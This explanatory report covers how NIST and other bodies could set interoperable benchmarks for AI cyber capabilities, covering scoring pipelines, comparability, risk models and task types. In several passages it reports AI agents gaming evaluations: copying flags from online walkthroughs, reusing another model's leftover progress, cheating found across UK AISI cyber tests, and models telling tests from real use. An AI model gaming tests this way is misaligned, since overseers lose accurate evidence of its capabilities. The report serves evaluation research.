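# Interoperable benchmarks for AI cyber capabilities, and how NIST and other standards bodies could set them

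## Cyber benchmarks, interoperability and what NIST does

Governments and AI companies often use benchmarks to test how well AI models can attack and defend computer systems. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with rules for running and scoring them, used to compare AI systems. But in practice, two laboratories can test the same model on the same tasks and publish results that aren't comparable.

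If a model has a 30% chance of solving each task on each attempt, a laboratory that allows one attempt per task will report a score of about 30%. A laboratory that allows ten attempts, and counts a task as solved if any of them succeeds, will report about 97%, because the chance of ten failures in a row is just under 3% (0.7^10). Both scores are correct, but an official comparing them could think they came from two very different models.

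In 2024 Zhang and colleagues published Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles from four competitions. When NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, ran Cybench, it used all 40 tasks and gave different models different numbers of attempts. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran only 35 of the tasks because of limits in its infrastructure, with 10 attempts per task for one model and 30 for the others, according to a summary page titled *Cybench*. Claude Opus 4.6 got a perfect score on those 35 tasks, so its score on the full set could be anything from 87.5% to 100%.

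An interoperable benchmark gives results that different laboratories, running it on different systems, can compare and reuse. Building one is partly a technical job, but it also depends on bodies with the standing to ask others to use it, such as NIST and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests the most advanced models for cyber capability.

### How a benchmark produces a score

Cybench consists of capture-the-flag tasks, which are self-contained security puzzles that the player solves by recovering a hidden string, the flag. In a simple task, the flag is a made-up string in a file on a small server, and the model has to retrieve it even though visitors have no permission to read the file.

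The environment is the computer system where the test runs. In this example, it consists of the server and a second machine for the model to work from, both isolated from real networks. For longer tests, evaluators build a cyber range, a simulated network where they can safely test multi-step attacks or defences.

A language model only produces text, so the evaluator needs a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts. The scaffold passes the model's commands to the machine and returns the results. It also enforces limits such as the token budget, which caps how much text the model may read and write during one attempt. When the model submits a string, a scorer compares it with the flag and records a success or a failure. The evaluator then reports the share of tasks solved, and a good report also describes the test conditions.

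Matching a string is about as objective as scoring gets, but a match shows only that the model has the right string, not how it got it. When NIST reviewed the transcripts of its Cybench runs, it found three instances in which OpenAI's GPT-5 had taken its answer from a flag or walkthrough on the internet, one in which OpenAI's o3 had, and none for the nine other models. An automatic scorer would have counted all four as solved. NIST now encourages other evaluators to consider transcript-review tools and to share their review methods when they report results.

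For benchmarks that put questions to a model, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, write the whole chain as a formula:

S(m) = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

The formula works from the inside out. D is the dataset of questions, and P is the way the evaluator words and formats them as prompts. I is inference, where the model m produces its answers under particular settings. In a test of an agent, the environment and the scaffold would belong mostly to I. E extracts an answer from the model's text and scores it, and A combines the individual scores into one number. A change at any stage can change the final score S, even if the model stays the same.

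Sometimes the score changes a lot. Berriche and colleagues audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models. One of the benchmarks, RedSage-Bench, ends the model's output at the first line break. Qwen3.6, an open-weight model, writes out its reasoning before it answers, and that reasoning contains a line break, so the software recorded an empty answer. When the auditors let the model finish and took the answer from the end, its score rose by 85.9 percentage points. This case is extreme and affected only one of the ten models. The eight benchmarks also consist of questions rather than live hacking tasks, so the size of the effect doesn't carry over directly to benchmarks like Cybench, although agent tests have more settings to get wrong.

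### Four levels of interoperability

Calling benchmarks "interoperable" can mean any of four things, roughly from easiest to hardest to achieve: that the same task files run on different test software, that laboratories apply the same conditions, that their scores share a scale, or that one body accepts another's result.

Task files that run anywhere are the least demanding of the four, and Cybench mostly has them, since a government centre and a company have both run it. Anthropic's five missing tasks show that portability can fail for mundane reasons. Berriche and colleagues made their eight question sets portable by building a common harness, a single piece of test software that could run all of them without changing the questions or the correct answers.

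Evaluators who run the same files may still be giving different tests, because the conditions also include the scaffold, token budget, time limit, internet access and hardware. In experiments that Anthropic described in February 2026, scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of general computer work, differed by 6 percentage points between the most and least generous computing set-ups. The company concluded that agents with different resources and time limits "aren't taking the same test". The practitioner's guide *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* gives GPT-4o's success rate as 17.5% with a plain command-line scaffold and between 10% and 15% with alternatives. When Berriche and colleagues held nine settings constant across their benchmarks, nine of the ten models moved by at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark.

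Testing every model under identical conditions makes for a fair comparison, but it may understate what every model can do, partly because different scaffolds suit different models. An evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do will put work into elicitation, the effort to draw out its best performance. The designers of a shared benchmark have to decide whether to compare models under the same conditions, measure each model's best performance, or report both.

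Nearly every benchmark reports a percentage, but the percentages can mean different things, so a common scale is harder to set than it looks. CTI-Bench and AthenaBench, two benchmarks about information on cyber threats, contain two pairs of similar tasks. Berriche and colleagues ranked the same ten models on each task and measured the agreement with Kendall's tau-b, a statistic that is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when one reverses the other. They got 0.29 for one pair and 0.24 for the other. Most of the disagreement came from the scoring rules, which differed in whether they gave partial credit and in how they treated answers that use another name for the same thing. Scores on a single benchmark can also cover different numbers of tasks. CyberGym, a benchmark of real software bugs, has 1,507 tasks, but some results cover only a 300-task subset. Tech Jack Solutions, a blog that collects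 CyberGym scores, warns against putting those results in one chart with Anthropic's result on the full set.

Acceptance means that one body relies on another's result without repeating the test. There is no clear public example yet for cyber capability. The closest is a March 2026 arrangement in which the GSA, which handles much of the US government's purchasing, works with NIST's AI centre on consistent ways to test models before federal staff use them. The GSA is adopting another agency's methods, which is much less than accepting its results. NIST (2026) also lists memoranda of understanding with AI developers, the UK AISI and the GSA, and says that such memoranda allow confidential sharing of evaluation results. But a body that receives a result can still repeat the test. Acceptance would save the most money and time, but it requires more than matching software. The second body also has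 to believe that the first was competent and had no reason to distort the result.

### What NIST can and cannot do

NIST is a non-regulatory measurement agency in the US Department of Commerce. Its work includes calibrating instruments, supplying reference materials, accrediting laboratories and maintaining the National Vulnerability Database, the government's catalogue of publicly known software flaws. AI evaluators already use this database. The benchmark CVE-Bench, for example, takes its 40 tasks from it. NIST's *Advancing Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) describes the agency's job in AI as developing the measurement science that others can use to build their tests.

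NIST also runs its own tests. Its AI centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which also announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can see the underlying ability. Developers take part by agreement, and any changes they make to a product after testing are voluntary. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ruled out regulation in May 2025, saying "we're not going to regulate it", as quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

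So a NIST benchmark would have influence only if people found it useful or a body with more power required them to use it. How much influence it had would depend on the type of document, and the word "standard" covers several types.

A guideline is voluntary advice published by an expert body. NIST often starts by asking the public for information or issuing a draft. In January 2026, NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* announced a set of questions from its AI centre on the security of AI agents. The centre received about 400 submissions, which are meant to inform later voluntary guidelines. NIST AI 800-2 is a draft guideline on automated benchmark evaluations.

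Standards development organisations such as ISO, IEC and ETSI adopt consensus standards through a formal process that requires broad agreement among participants. NIST takes part in that process but does not control it. NIST can contribute a "zero draft", a preliminary text that it makes as thorough as it can with outside contributors and then submits to the private-sector-led process. The process is slow. Jesse Dunietz, who works on AI standards at NIST, said in GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up* (2026) that the standards community had barely worked out how to measure older predictive systems when agents arrived.

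A regulation has the force of law, and it can make a guideline or consensus standard compulsory by referring to it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most efforts to manage AI risk remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some practices into legal requirements. In the United States, the president can also set a threshold by executive order, such as the classified threshold for cyber capability in Executive Order 14409.

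Cybench is close to being a de facto standard, which people use because other people use it. No standards organisation has adopted it, but it appears in the work of both NIST and Anthropic, a leading developer. The weakness of a standard that emerges this way is that nobody is responsible for maintaining it. In Anthropic's summary of its Cybench results, the two strongest models both have perfect scores, so the benchmark no longer separates them, which evaluators call saturation.

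### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The part of NIST that tests advanced models has had three names in three years. According to FedScoop, the Biden administration announced it as the US AI Safety Institute at the AI Safety Summit in the UK in November 2023. By June 2024 it had offices in San Francisco and Washington and the support of a consortium of more than 280 organisations. NIST was already seeking comparability between countries, and listed "aligned evaluations" and shared guidance on testing among the aims of an international network of such institutes (NIST, 2024).

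On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk quotes his promise that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". Its mission also changed. The centre became industry's main point of contact in government for testing, and its tasks now included assessing foreign rivals' models, guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of US technology abroad, and helping to ensure US dominance of international AI standards.

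Cyber testing continued after the change and may have become more central. The centre leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and it concentrates on "demonstrable risks", with cybersecurity as its first listed example. Its goal of dominance could make a shared international benchmark harder to establish, since other governments may hesitate to adopt a test from a body with that goal.

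CAISI's latest name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), follows from an executive order of 29 September 2026, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order, which appears in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law permits. By 30 September, NIST had renamed its general topic page on AI, which dates from 2017, to *Super intelligence* (2017). The name CAISSI was in use by 12 October, when it appeared in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

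The mission did not change this time. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the center's tasks almost word for word as SSTI, a non-profit that follows science policy, and ETCentric reported them in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

The centre's position did change in 2026. According to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), published on 8 November, the centre has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been filling in. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this will let politics influence the findings,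 while others think closeness to the president could bring the centre more money and prominence.

The centre had also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began to ask why it no longer released reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. It has since resumed publishing in one form, with a draft guideline, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which it opened for public comment from 24 November to 22 February. "Uplift" means how much an AI system adds to what people can do without it. The draft contains advice on method, but an outside laboratory also needs the centre's test results to check its own results against.

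### The AI Action Plan's request

NIST's mandate to work on comparable tests comes from America's AI Action Plan, which the White House released on 23 July 2025. NIST says the plan contains more than 90 recommendations, over 25 of which name NIST. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counts 103 recommendations and finds progress on a majority. One recommendation is for NIST to convene its AI Consortium, the successor to the 2023 group, and establish a new measurement science with it to identify "proven, scalable, and interoperable techniques and metrics to promote the development of AI".

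Under the previous administration, NIST had already planned community evaluations to advance "interoperable testing methodologies and testbeds". The plan kept that aim and set it alongside other evaluation tasks for the agency. NIST is to publish guidelines for federal agencies to evaluate AI systems themselves, support the science of measuring AI models, and hold meetings at least twice a year at which evaluators share what they have learned. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also lists investment in secure testbeds, where agencies can try systems out in realistic settings. Hansen reports in *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews* that the plan also assigns CAISI to evaluate the most advanced models for national security risks, together with agencies that have expertise in cyber risks.

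None of this requires NIST to produce a cyber benchmark. The phrase about interoperable metrics concerns AI in general. NIST's own summary of its tasks under the plan includes only one benchmark, a voluntary one for detecting deepfakes, to accompany a formal guideline. Pairing a benchmark with a guideline may be the best available model for cyber. NIST would start with an evaluation programme it already runs, write up the method as guidance, and publish a test kit with data and a scoring system alongside it. It planned to release the first deepfake kit in September 2026.

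The consortium has not yet taken up cyber either. When NIST relaunched it in May 2026, it announced six task groups. A cyber benchmark could use the work of three of them, which will write zero drafts on testing, look for gaps in evaluation methods, and produce templates for documenting datasets, models and tests. Another revives earlier work on chemical and biological security. None of the six focuses on the hacking ability of AI models. CAISI handles that work instead, along with TRAINS, a task force of federal agencies that it chairs, whose members include the National Security Agency and the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security. The centre's agreements with developers allow for testing in classified settings, so the laboratories that would have to run a shared cyber benchmark may never learn much about the government's own experience with one.

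## Deciding what the benchmark has to measure

Before they choose any tasks, the designers of a shared cyber benchmark have to know which decisions its results will inform. Developers, governments, buyers and defenders need different measurements of how well AI can hack.

| Decision | Question behind it | Most useful measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Release | How much harm could the public do with this model? | Best performance on attack tasks, and how well the safeguards hold |
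| Access | Would limiting the users reduce that harm enough? | How reliably identity checks and monitoring keep attackers out |
| Procurement | Will the product do a particular security job safely? | Success and false alarms on defensive tasks in the product's normal settings, and resistance to hijacking |
| Defence planning | What will attackers be able to do, and how soon? | Trends across many models, including free ones, at a cost attackers can afford |

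Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, is a good example of how one score can support different answers. It completed all 32 steps of an attack on a simulated corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts. No model from before 2026 had managed it once. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, estimate what that ability would mean under different release conditions. For each type of attack, they calculate the expected harm per year:

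E[H] = N × P × h

N is the number of attempts, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm when it does. The formula subtracts the harm that would happen without AI, adds up the types of attack, and multiplies the total by an exposure factor. The factor is 1 if anyone with an account can use the model over the internet and lower if only vetted users can. It can exceed 1 for an open-weight model, because anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards.

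Under their central assumptions, public access to a model like Mythos Preview would cause far more than $1 billion a year in extra harm. A programme for vetted users would stay below that amount only if it cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level, which implies that public access would cause roughly $67 billion a year in harm. So the developer shouldn't release the model to everyone, but might be able to give it to vetted security companies. The score of 6 out of 10 is the same in both cases, so the decision about vetted companies depends on other evidence, such as how often identity checks admit the wrong people, how often users get around the monitoring, and how easily someone could steal an account or the model itself.

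The dollar figures are rough. Anterola and colleagues chose most of the inputs themselves, and the $1 billion limit comes from a California law that applies it to a single incident, not a year's total. Their conclusion about public access holds across the full range of estimates they use for global cybercrime damage, but their conclusion about vetted access depends heavily on their assumptions. Neither calculation would help a hospital find out whether the model can repair its software.

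### What a standard would have to cover

A standard that informed all four decisions would have to cover what attacks a model can carry out on its own, how much it helps human attackers, how well it defends, how well its safeguards prevent misuse, and how well the AI system itself resists attack. A single benchmark doesn't have to measure all five, but its documentation should list the ones it leaves out.

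Autonomous offence includes finding flaws in software, building exploits for them, moving through a network, and disrupting industrial systems. These abilities need separate scores because they don't improve at the same rate. According to an outside analysis that Anterola and colleagues cite, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in building exploits, but its lead in finding flaws was less clear.

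A benchmark also needs tests of whole attacks, because most attacks fail if any one step fails. If a model has a 90% chance of completing each of ten steps, given that the earlier ones worked, it will complete all ten only 35% of the time (0.9^10). A high score on a simulated network shows that the model can carry out the full sequence in that environment, but not how often it would succeed against real companies, which have different systems and may have staff watching for intruders. A low score is even harder to interpret, because a model that fails might succeed with a larger token budget. On the 32-step network, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

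There is a lack of public evidence on whether AI can attack industrial systems. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack, two of which end in sabotage of critical infrastructure. It estimates the effect of AI on all nine from only two benchmarks: Cybench, a set of security puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. Success on either is weak evidence that a model could disrupt a power station.

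To measure how much a model helps human attackers, evaluators compare people who have the model with people who don't. The result depends on how skilled those people are. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which an AI system researched its targets and wrote fraudulent emails to them. The click rate was 54%, about the same as for emails by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary fraudulent emails. That is a very large improvement for a beginner, whereas an expert would save time but wouldn't get more clicks.

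Jackson and colleagues found that company safety frameworks often don't specify whether the attacker is a novice or an expert. Many frameworks also compare a new model with earlier AI systems, although comparing it with people who have no AI would be more informative. Each small increase can then look acceptable, even if the total is large. Even a well-designed trial can't show how many people would try to use the model for crime.

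Defence includes finding flaws, patching them and detecting attacks. For detection, the benchmark has to report false alarms as well as successes. If one email in 1,000 is malicious, a detector that catches 97% of malicious emails and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones will produce about ten false alarms for every malicious email it catches. In the research on fraudulent emails that Jackson and colleagues cite, Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of the malicious messages in the sample with no false alarms. But a defence score doesn't show whether organisations can afford the tool, set it up properly or install the patches it writes.

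Safeguards include training a model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its output and blocking abusive users. The usual measure is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) criticises this measure for treating all kinds of harmful request as equally common. Real users make some kinds far more often than others, so two models with similar refusal rates can differ by a factor of ten or more in estimated real-world exposure.

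Evaluators also hire red teams, testers who try to make a model misbehave, but a red team's failure can be weak evidence that the model lacks a dangerous capability. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates how much evidence a failure provides. Suppose a test has 520 prompts, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of drawing out the dangerous behaviour if the model has the capability, and a 1 in 2,000 chance of a false positive if it doesn't. A test with no successes then provides 0.38 bits of evidence against the capability. Someone who initially put the chance that the model had it at 50% should lower that to about 44%. To learn the first rate, evaluators need to run the test on a reference model that definitely has the capability. A benchmark for safeguards should include such a model, because otherwise a clean result could just mean that the test was weak.

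The last area is the security of the AI system itself. An attacker who hijacks an AI agent can use its access to files, accounts and other software. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a draft NIST taxonomy (Hamin, 2026), classifies attacks on AI systems by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the system's life at which they happen. The draft focuses on attacks on agents, and NIST is taking comments on it until 18 December (NIST, 2026). A benchmark could use these categories to specify which attackers it simulates, since a low hijacking rate doesn't show how well an agent resists attackers that weren't tested. An agent may also have a low rate simply because it isn't capable enough to carry out the attacker's instructions.

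The benchmark needs separate scores for security against hijacking and safeguards against misuse, because an agent could resist every hijacking attempt and still help its authorised user attack someone else. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering a similar division in its incident-response guidance, with one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems and possibly another on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

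### How NIST's Cyber AI Profile divides the field

NIST's draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (NIST IR 8596; Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) divides AI and cybersecurity into three focus areas. "Secure" covers the cybersecurity problems that arise when an organisation builds AI into its systems, "Defend" covers using AI to improve cyber defence, and "Thwart" covers building resilience against attacks that use AI.

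Of these focus areas, Secure corresponds fairly well to the coverage list's entry on the security of the AI system, and Defend to its entry on defence. Thwart concerns the same attacks as autonomous offence and help for human attackers, but from the victim's side. Goodwin Procter's *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance* (2026) lists some of the threats that companies would prepare for under Thwart, including deepfakes aimed at their staff and autonomous agents that exploit flaws. A developer's safeguards against misuse have no focus area of their own.

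The profile also has a different purpose from a benchmark. It gives organisations voluntary guidance, organised under the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Working Session Roles and Formats Slides Slido* (2026) explains that the profile helps organisations measure their own practices. A bank could follow the whole profile without learning which of two models is better at hacking. But the profile could help the bank work out which defensive jobs it needs AI for, and a benchmark could then test models on those jobs.

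The profile is also unfinished. NIST took comments on the preliminary draft from 16 December 2025 to 30 January 2026 and planned to release the next version, the initial public draft, in 2026. In May, NIST manager Victoria Pillitteri expected the profile "sometime this summer", according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines*. On 14 November, the project page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments" and showed no initial public draft. NIST's roadmap includes another public workshop before the final version.

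The "SI" in the new title comes from the executive order that gave CAISSI its new name. Space.com reports in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* that the order keeps the government's existing definition of AI, so the change doesn't narrow the subject to superhuman systems.

### Capability and risk

Capability is what a model can do. Risk also depends on who uses the model, how often, against whom and with what consequences. Murray and colleagues calculate risk from four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success.

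If 100 criminal groups each attempt ten attacks a year, with a 5% success rate and $200,000 of damage per success, the expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI doubles the success rate, the expected damage rises to $20 million. If it also doubles the number of attempts each group makes, the figure rises to $40 million. A benchmark of hacking skill provides evidence mainly about the success rate, so someone has to estimate the other factors from crime data, surveys and intelligence about attackers. In the nine models that Murray and colleagues built, all four factors contributed to the increase in risk, and no single factor was the main contributor in every model.

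A benchmark score doesn't provide even the success rate for the calculation. A model that solves 30% of a benchmark's tasks won't necessarily succeed in 30% of real attacks, because the tasks aren't a random sample of real targets. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* warns against treating such frequencies as calibrated probabilities of harm.

Companies haven't agreed on whether their thresholds should concern capability or risk. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 defines a "High" level of cyber capability by what a model can do, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 refers instead to additional expected harm. Anterola and colleagues point out that the same model could cross OpenAI's threshold and not Google DeepMind's. A shared benchmark could give both companies the same test results, but it couldn't determine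 which kind of threshold they should use.

Evidence about real attacks can fill some of the gap. Jackson and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 investigation of a Chinese state-sponsored group, which found that AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign. This shows that a capable attacker had the access and motive to use AI this way, which no laboratory test could establish. Real incidents can also reveal abilities that tests miss. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

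### Combining the evidence in a Bayesian network

In January 2026, Jackson and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a way to combine evaluation results with evidence about threats. They use a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which arrows show which variables influence others, and probabilities show how strongly. The method goes roughly like this:

1. State the outcome to avoid, for example that AI changes attackers' methods faster than defenders can respond.
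2. Break it down into variables that someone can measure or estimate, and give each a few possible states.
3. Draw an arrow from each variable to the ones it influences.
4. Assign starting probabilities. A variable that depends on others needs a probability for every combination of their states.
5. When new evidence arrives, such as a benchmark result or a report on recent attacks, update the probabilities throughout the network.
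6. Compare the probability of the outcome with a limit, and keep checking the network against real incidents.

Jackson and colleagues illustrate the idea with phishing. Their diagram includes the AI's command of language on the attacking side and email filtering on the defending side, and ends with whether an employee opens a malicious email.

A smaller version with invented numbers shows how the calculation works. Suppose experts think there is a 50% chance that a new model writes fraudulent emails at an expert level, and that 60% of companies have strong email filters. They estimate the chance that an employee opens a malicious email as follows:

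| | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes at expert level | 10% | 50% |
| Model writes below expert level | 2% | 10% |

If the model writes at an expert level, the overall chance is 26% (0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 50%). If it doesn't, the chance is 5.2%. The two possibilities are equally likely, so the starting estimate is 15.6%, which is below the 20% limit officials have set.

The model then passes a test of persuasive writing. Experts think that 90% of expert-level models would pass, along with 20% of weaker ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that this model is at expert level rises from 50% to 82%:

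(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.82

The chance that an employee opens the email rises to 22.2%, over the limit. If a survey then finds that 90% of companies now have strong filters, the estimate falls to 12.0%, lower than at the start, even though the model is more capable than the experts first thought.

The weak point is the numbers that experts supply. If another expert puts the chance of an expert-level email getting past a strong filter and being opened at 30% instead of 10%, the final estimate rises from 12.0% to 26.7%. That puts the model over the limit again, even though the test result and the survey haven't changed. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that there is no standard method for turning evaluation results into probabilities, that data on AI-enabled attacks is sparse, and that experts often disagree about how serious the threats are. They also warn that industry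 reports may exaggerate some threats to increase demand for security products.

Murray and colleagues had already tried something similar. Their networks start from a benchmark result, multiply the probabilities of the steps in an attack, and combine the product with the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to estimate how AI would change these factors for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company. The experts discussed their estimates in a workshop and then revised them.

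The experts disagreed most about quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage, and they disagreed more as the benchmark tasks got harder. One expert's estimate was three times lower than the baseline without AI, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The calculation multiplies four factors together, so errors can compound. If all four are too high by a factor of two, the final figure is 16 times too high. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions for now.

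They also tried using language models as simulated experts. The models' probability estimates were on average within 6% of the human ones, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. In some cases, the resulting increase in total risk was less than a tenth of the human experts' figure. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) tests this approach further by asking language models to estimate how well AI agents will do on three cyber benchmarks and comparing their answers with published results. Close agreement would show that language models can predict benchmark scores. Estimating real harm from those scores is harder, and there are few known answers to check the estimates against.

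Bayesian networks are still useful for showing which uncertainties matter. In the small example, the most valuable next step would be to measure how often expert-level emails get past strong filters, rather than to run another writing test. A shared benchmark should therefore report separate abilities in enough detail for others to use in their risk models, and leave the risk estimate out of the score. Most existing benchmarks are poor inputs for risk models. Murray and colleagues considered about two dozen and used only Cybench and BountyBench, partly because many of the others rely on multiple-choice questions or on language models as graders.

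### The dual-use objection

Attackers and defenders use many of the same skills, including finding software flaws, so a benchmark that measures this skill largely can't separate danger from benefit. Anterola and colleagues cite a system called TitanCA, whose AI agents found 203 previously unknown flaws in open-source software. The system would get the same score whether its operators reported the flaws so developers could fix them, or criminals ran it and kept the flaws secret to use them.

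The objection is weaker for the work that comes after finding a flaw. An attacker has to exploit the flaw, while a defender has to write a patch that removes it without breaking the software, and a model could be better at one than the other. BountyBench already tests both, along with detection, and reports the three success rates separately. In the research on fraudulent emails, the AI's emails had a 54% click rate, and the AI had a 97.25% detection rate as a defender. Averaging those rates into one "cyber score" would hide the separate results that both groups need.

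Separate scores still don't show whether a model helps attackers or defenders more overall. A model that can exploit 40% of a set of flaws and patch 60% of them could still help attackers more, because a patch protects nobody until people install it, and an attacker may need only one unpatched flaw. The balance also depends on who gets the model first. If a developer gives defenders access a few months before everyone else, they can fix flaws before most attackers have the same tool, but the model's scores wouldn't change.

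The objection is a good reason not to publish a single score or treat every increase in cyber capability as an increase in danger, but it isn't a reason to stop measuring. A shared benchmark could test how well a model finds, exploits and patches the same set of flaws under the same conditions, and report a result for each task. Officials could then see whether a new model has improved more at attack or at defence, and combine that with what they know about who will have access and how quickly organisations install patches.

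## Choosing the tasks, from exam questions to simulated networks

Once designers know which abilities they want to measure, they need tasks that require those abilities. Tasks range from multiple-choice questions to attacks on real phones. A more realistic task usually gives better evidence of what a model could do to a real company, but it takes longer to build and is harder for a second laboratory to repeat.

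Most tasks in the field fall into five types. From least to most realistic, they are question sets, capture-the-flag tasks, real software flaws, cyber ranges, and live targets with no planted flaw.

### Question sets

A question set tests what a model knows about security. The evaluator sends the model questions, usually multiple-choice, and software compares the answers with a key. CyberMetric has about 10,000 questions on subjects such as cryptography and network security, and SecEval has more than 2,000. Neither requires a simulated machine for the model to attack, so almost any laboratory can run them cheaply.

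*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches et al., 2025) includes both in a "meta-benchmark", a collection of tests that run in one framework. It also contains capture-the-flag tasks, cyber ranges, tests of how models handle personal data, and contests in which agents attack and defend at the same time. Leading models scored about 70% on the knowledge questions, but 20–40% in the attack-and-defence contests and 22% on tasks involving robots.

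The size of that gap is hard to interpret because the percentages come from different kinds of test. Guessing gives the right answer to a four-option question 25% of the time but almost never produces a flag. Still, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues are right that someone can know how an attack works without being able to carry it out. An attacker has to notice when a step has failed and try something else, and question sets don't test that.

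Officials can learn very little from a high score on a question set about how dangerous a model is. A low score is somewhat more useful, provided the scoring software has read the answers properly, because a model that lacks basic knowledge is unlikely to be a strong attacker. Question sets are most useful to buyers who want a model for work that resembles answering questions, such as classifying reports of new flaws.

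### Capture-the-flag tasks

Capture-the-flag tasks, such as those in Cybench, require the model to carry out an attack instead of describing one. Each task usually tests a single skill, like finding the weakness in a small website, and the model succeeds if it recovers the flag.

UK AISI's narrow cyber suite is a large set of these tasks, ranging from non-expert to expert level. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded on expert-level tasks 73% of the time, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The Decoder reports a later comparison by the institute in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. By then, every leading model had fully solved the basic tasks.

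The institute rates each task's difficulty by how long an expert would need to complete it. It timed people on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. The longest task would take an expert 12 hours, but only six would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the institute keeps this low limit to compare models over time, although the limit understates what they can do. Without it, the best models succeed so often that the suite can't measure how long a task they can handle.

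Capture-the-flag tasks are also cheap to run. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, describe a set of tasks that RAND, a US research organisation, first gave to human participants. The participants had eight hours and help from chatbots from August 2025, but almost never solved the harder tasks. The researchers then gave the same tasks to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with prompts that contained no real security knowledge. It solved each task in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20.

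One of RAND's agents saved time by building on progress that a different model had left on the target machine. If an evaluator doesn't reset the machine between runs, the second model gets partial credit for the first one's work. Agents take other shortcuts too. In July 2026, UK AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

The mix of skills in a set also affects the score. Irregular, a company that tests the hacking ability of AI models, has a set of 22 short tasks called Atomic Challenges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's model averaged a 100% success rate on network attacks and 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, but only 52% on evading detection. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 94%, 85% and 51%. A set with no evasion tasks would make GPT-6 Astra look as if it had every skill an attacker needs, and would leave out the one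 skill in which it had barely improved.

Even a well-known task set can exist in several versions. CAIBench uses 38 of Cybench's tasks, and this subset is a third version of the test, alongside NIST's and Anthropic's.

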